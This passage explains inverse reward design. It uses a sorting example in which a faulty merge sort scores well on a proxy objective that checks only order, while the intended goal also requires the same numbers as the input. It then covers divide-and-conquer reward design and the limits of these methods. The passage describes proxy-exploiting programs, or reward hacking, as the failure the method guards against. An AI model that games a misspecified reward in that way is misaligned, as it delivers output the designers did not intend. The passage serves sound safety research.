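In the sorting task, for example, the author may want output that is merely in order, or output that is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Among ordinary sorting routines, a formula that counts ordered outputs leads to good programs under either objective, so it is about equally likely under both. The formula therefore gives no reason to rule out the stricter objective. The difference matters only when an unusual candidate appears:

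| Candidate | If order is all that matters | If the numbers must also match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct merge sort | 19.95 | 19.95 |
| Faulty merge sort | 19.98 | −0.02 |

A cautious system would choose the correct program because it does well under both objectives. Even a system that maximises the expected score would choose it, unless it assigned the stricter objective less than a 0.15% chance of being the right one.

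*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by having people write a separate formula for each of several situations. Each formula gives more evidence about the same underlying goal. For sorting, a team could write one formula for plain numbers and another for customer records, where the order of records with the same date also matters.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report promising results for planning agents that move into unfamiliar surroundings, not for evolved code. The method also needs a list of possible objectives that includes the right one. If nobody thinks to include "the numbers must match", the faulty program still wins. A system that distrusts unfamiliar programs may also reject a new algorithm that is better than anything its users had imagined.
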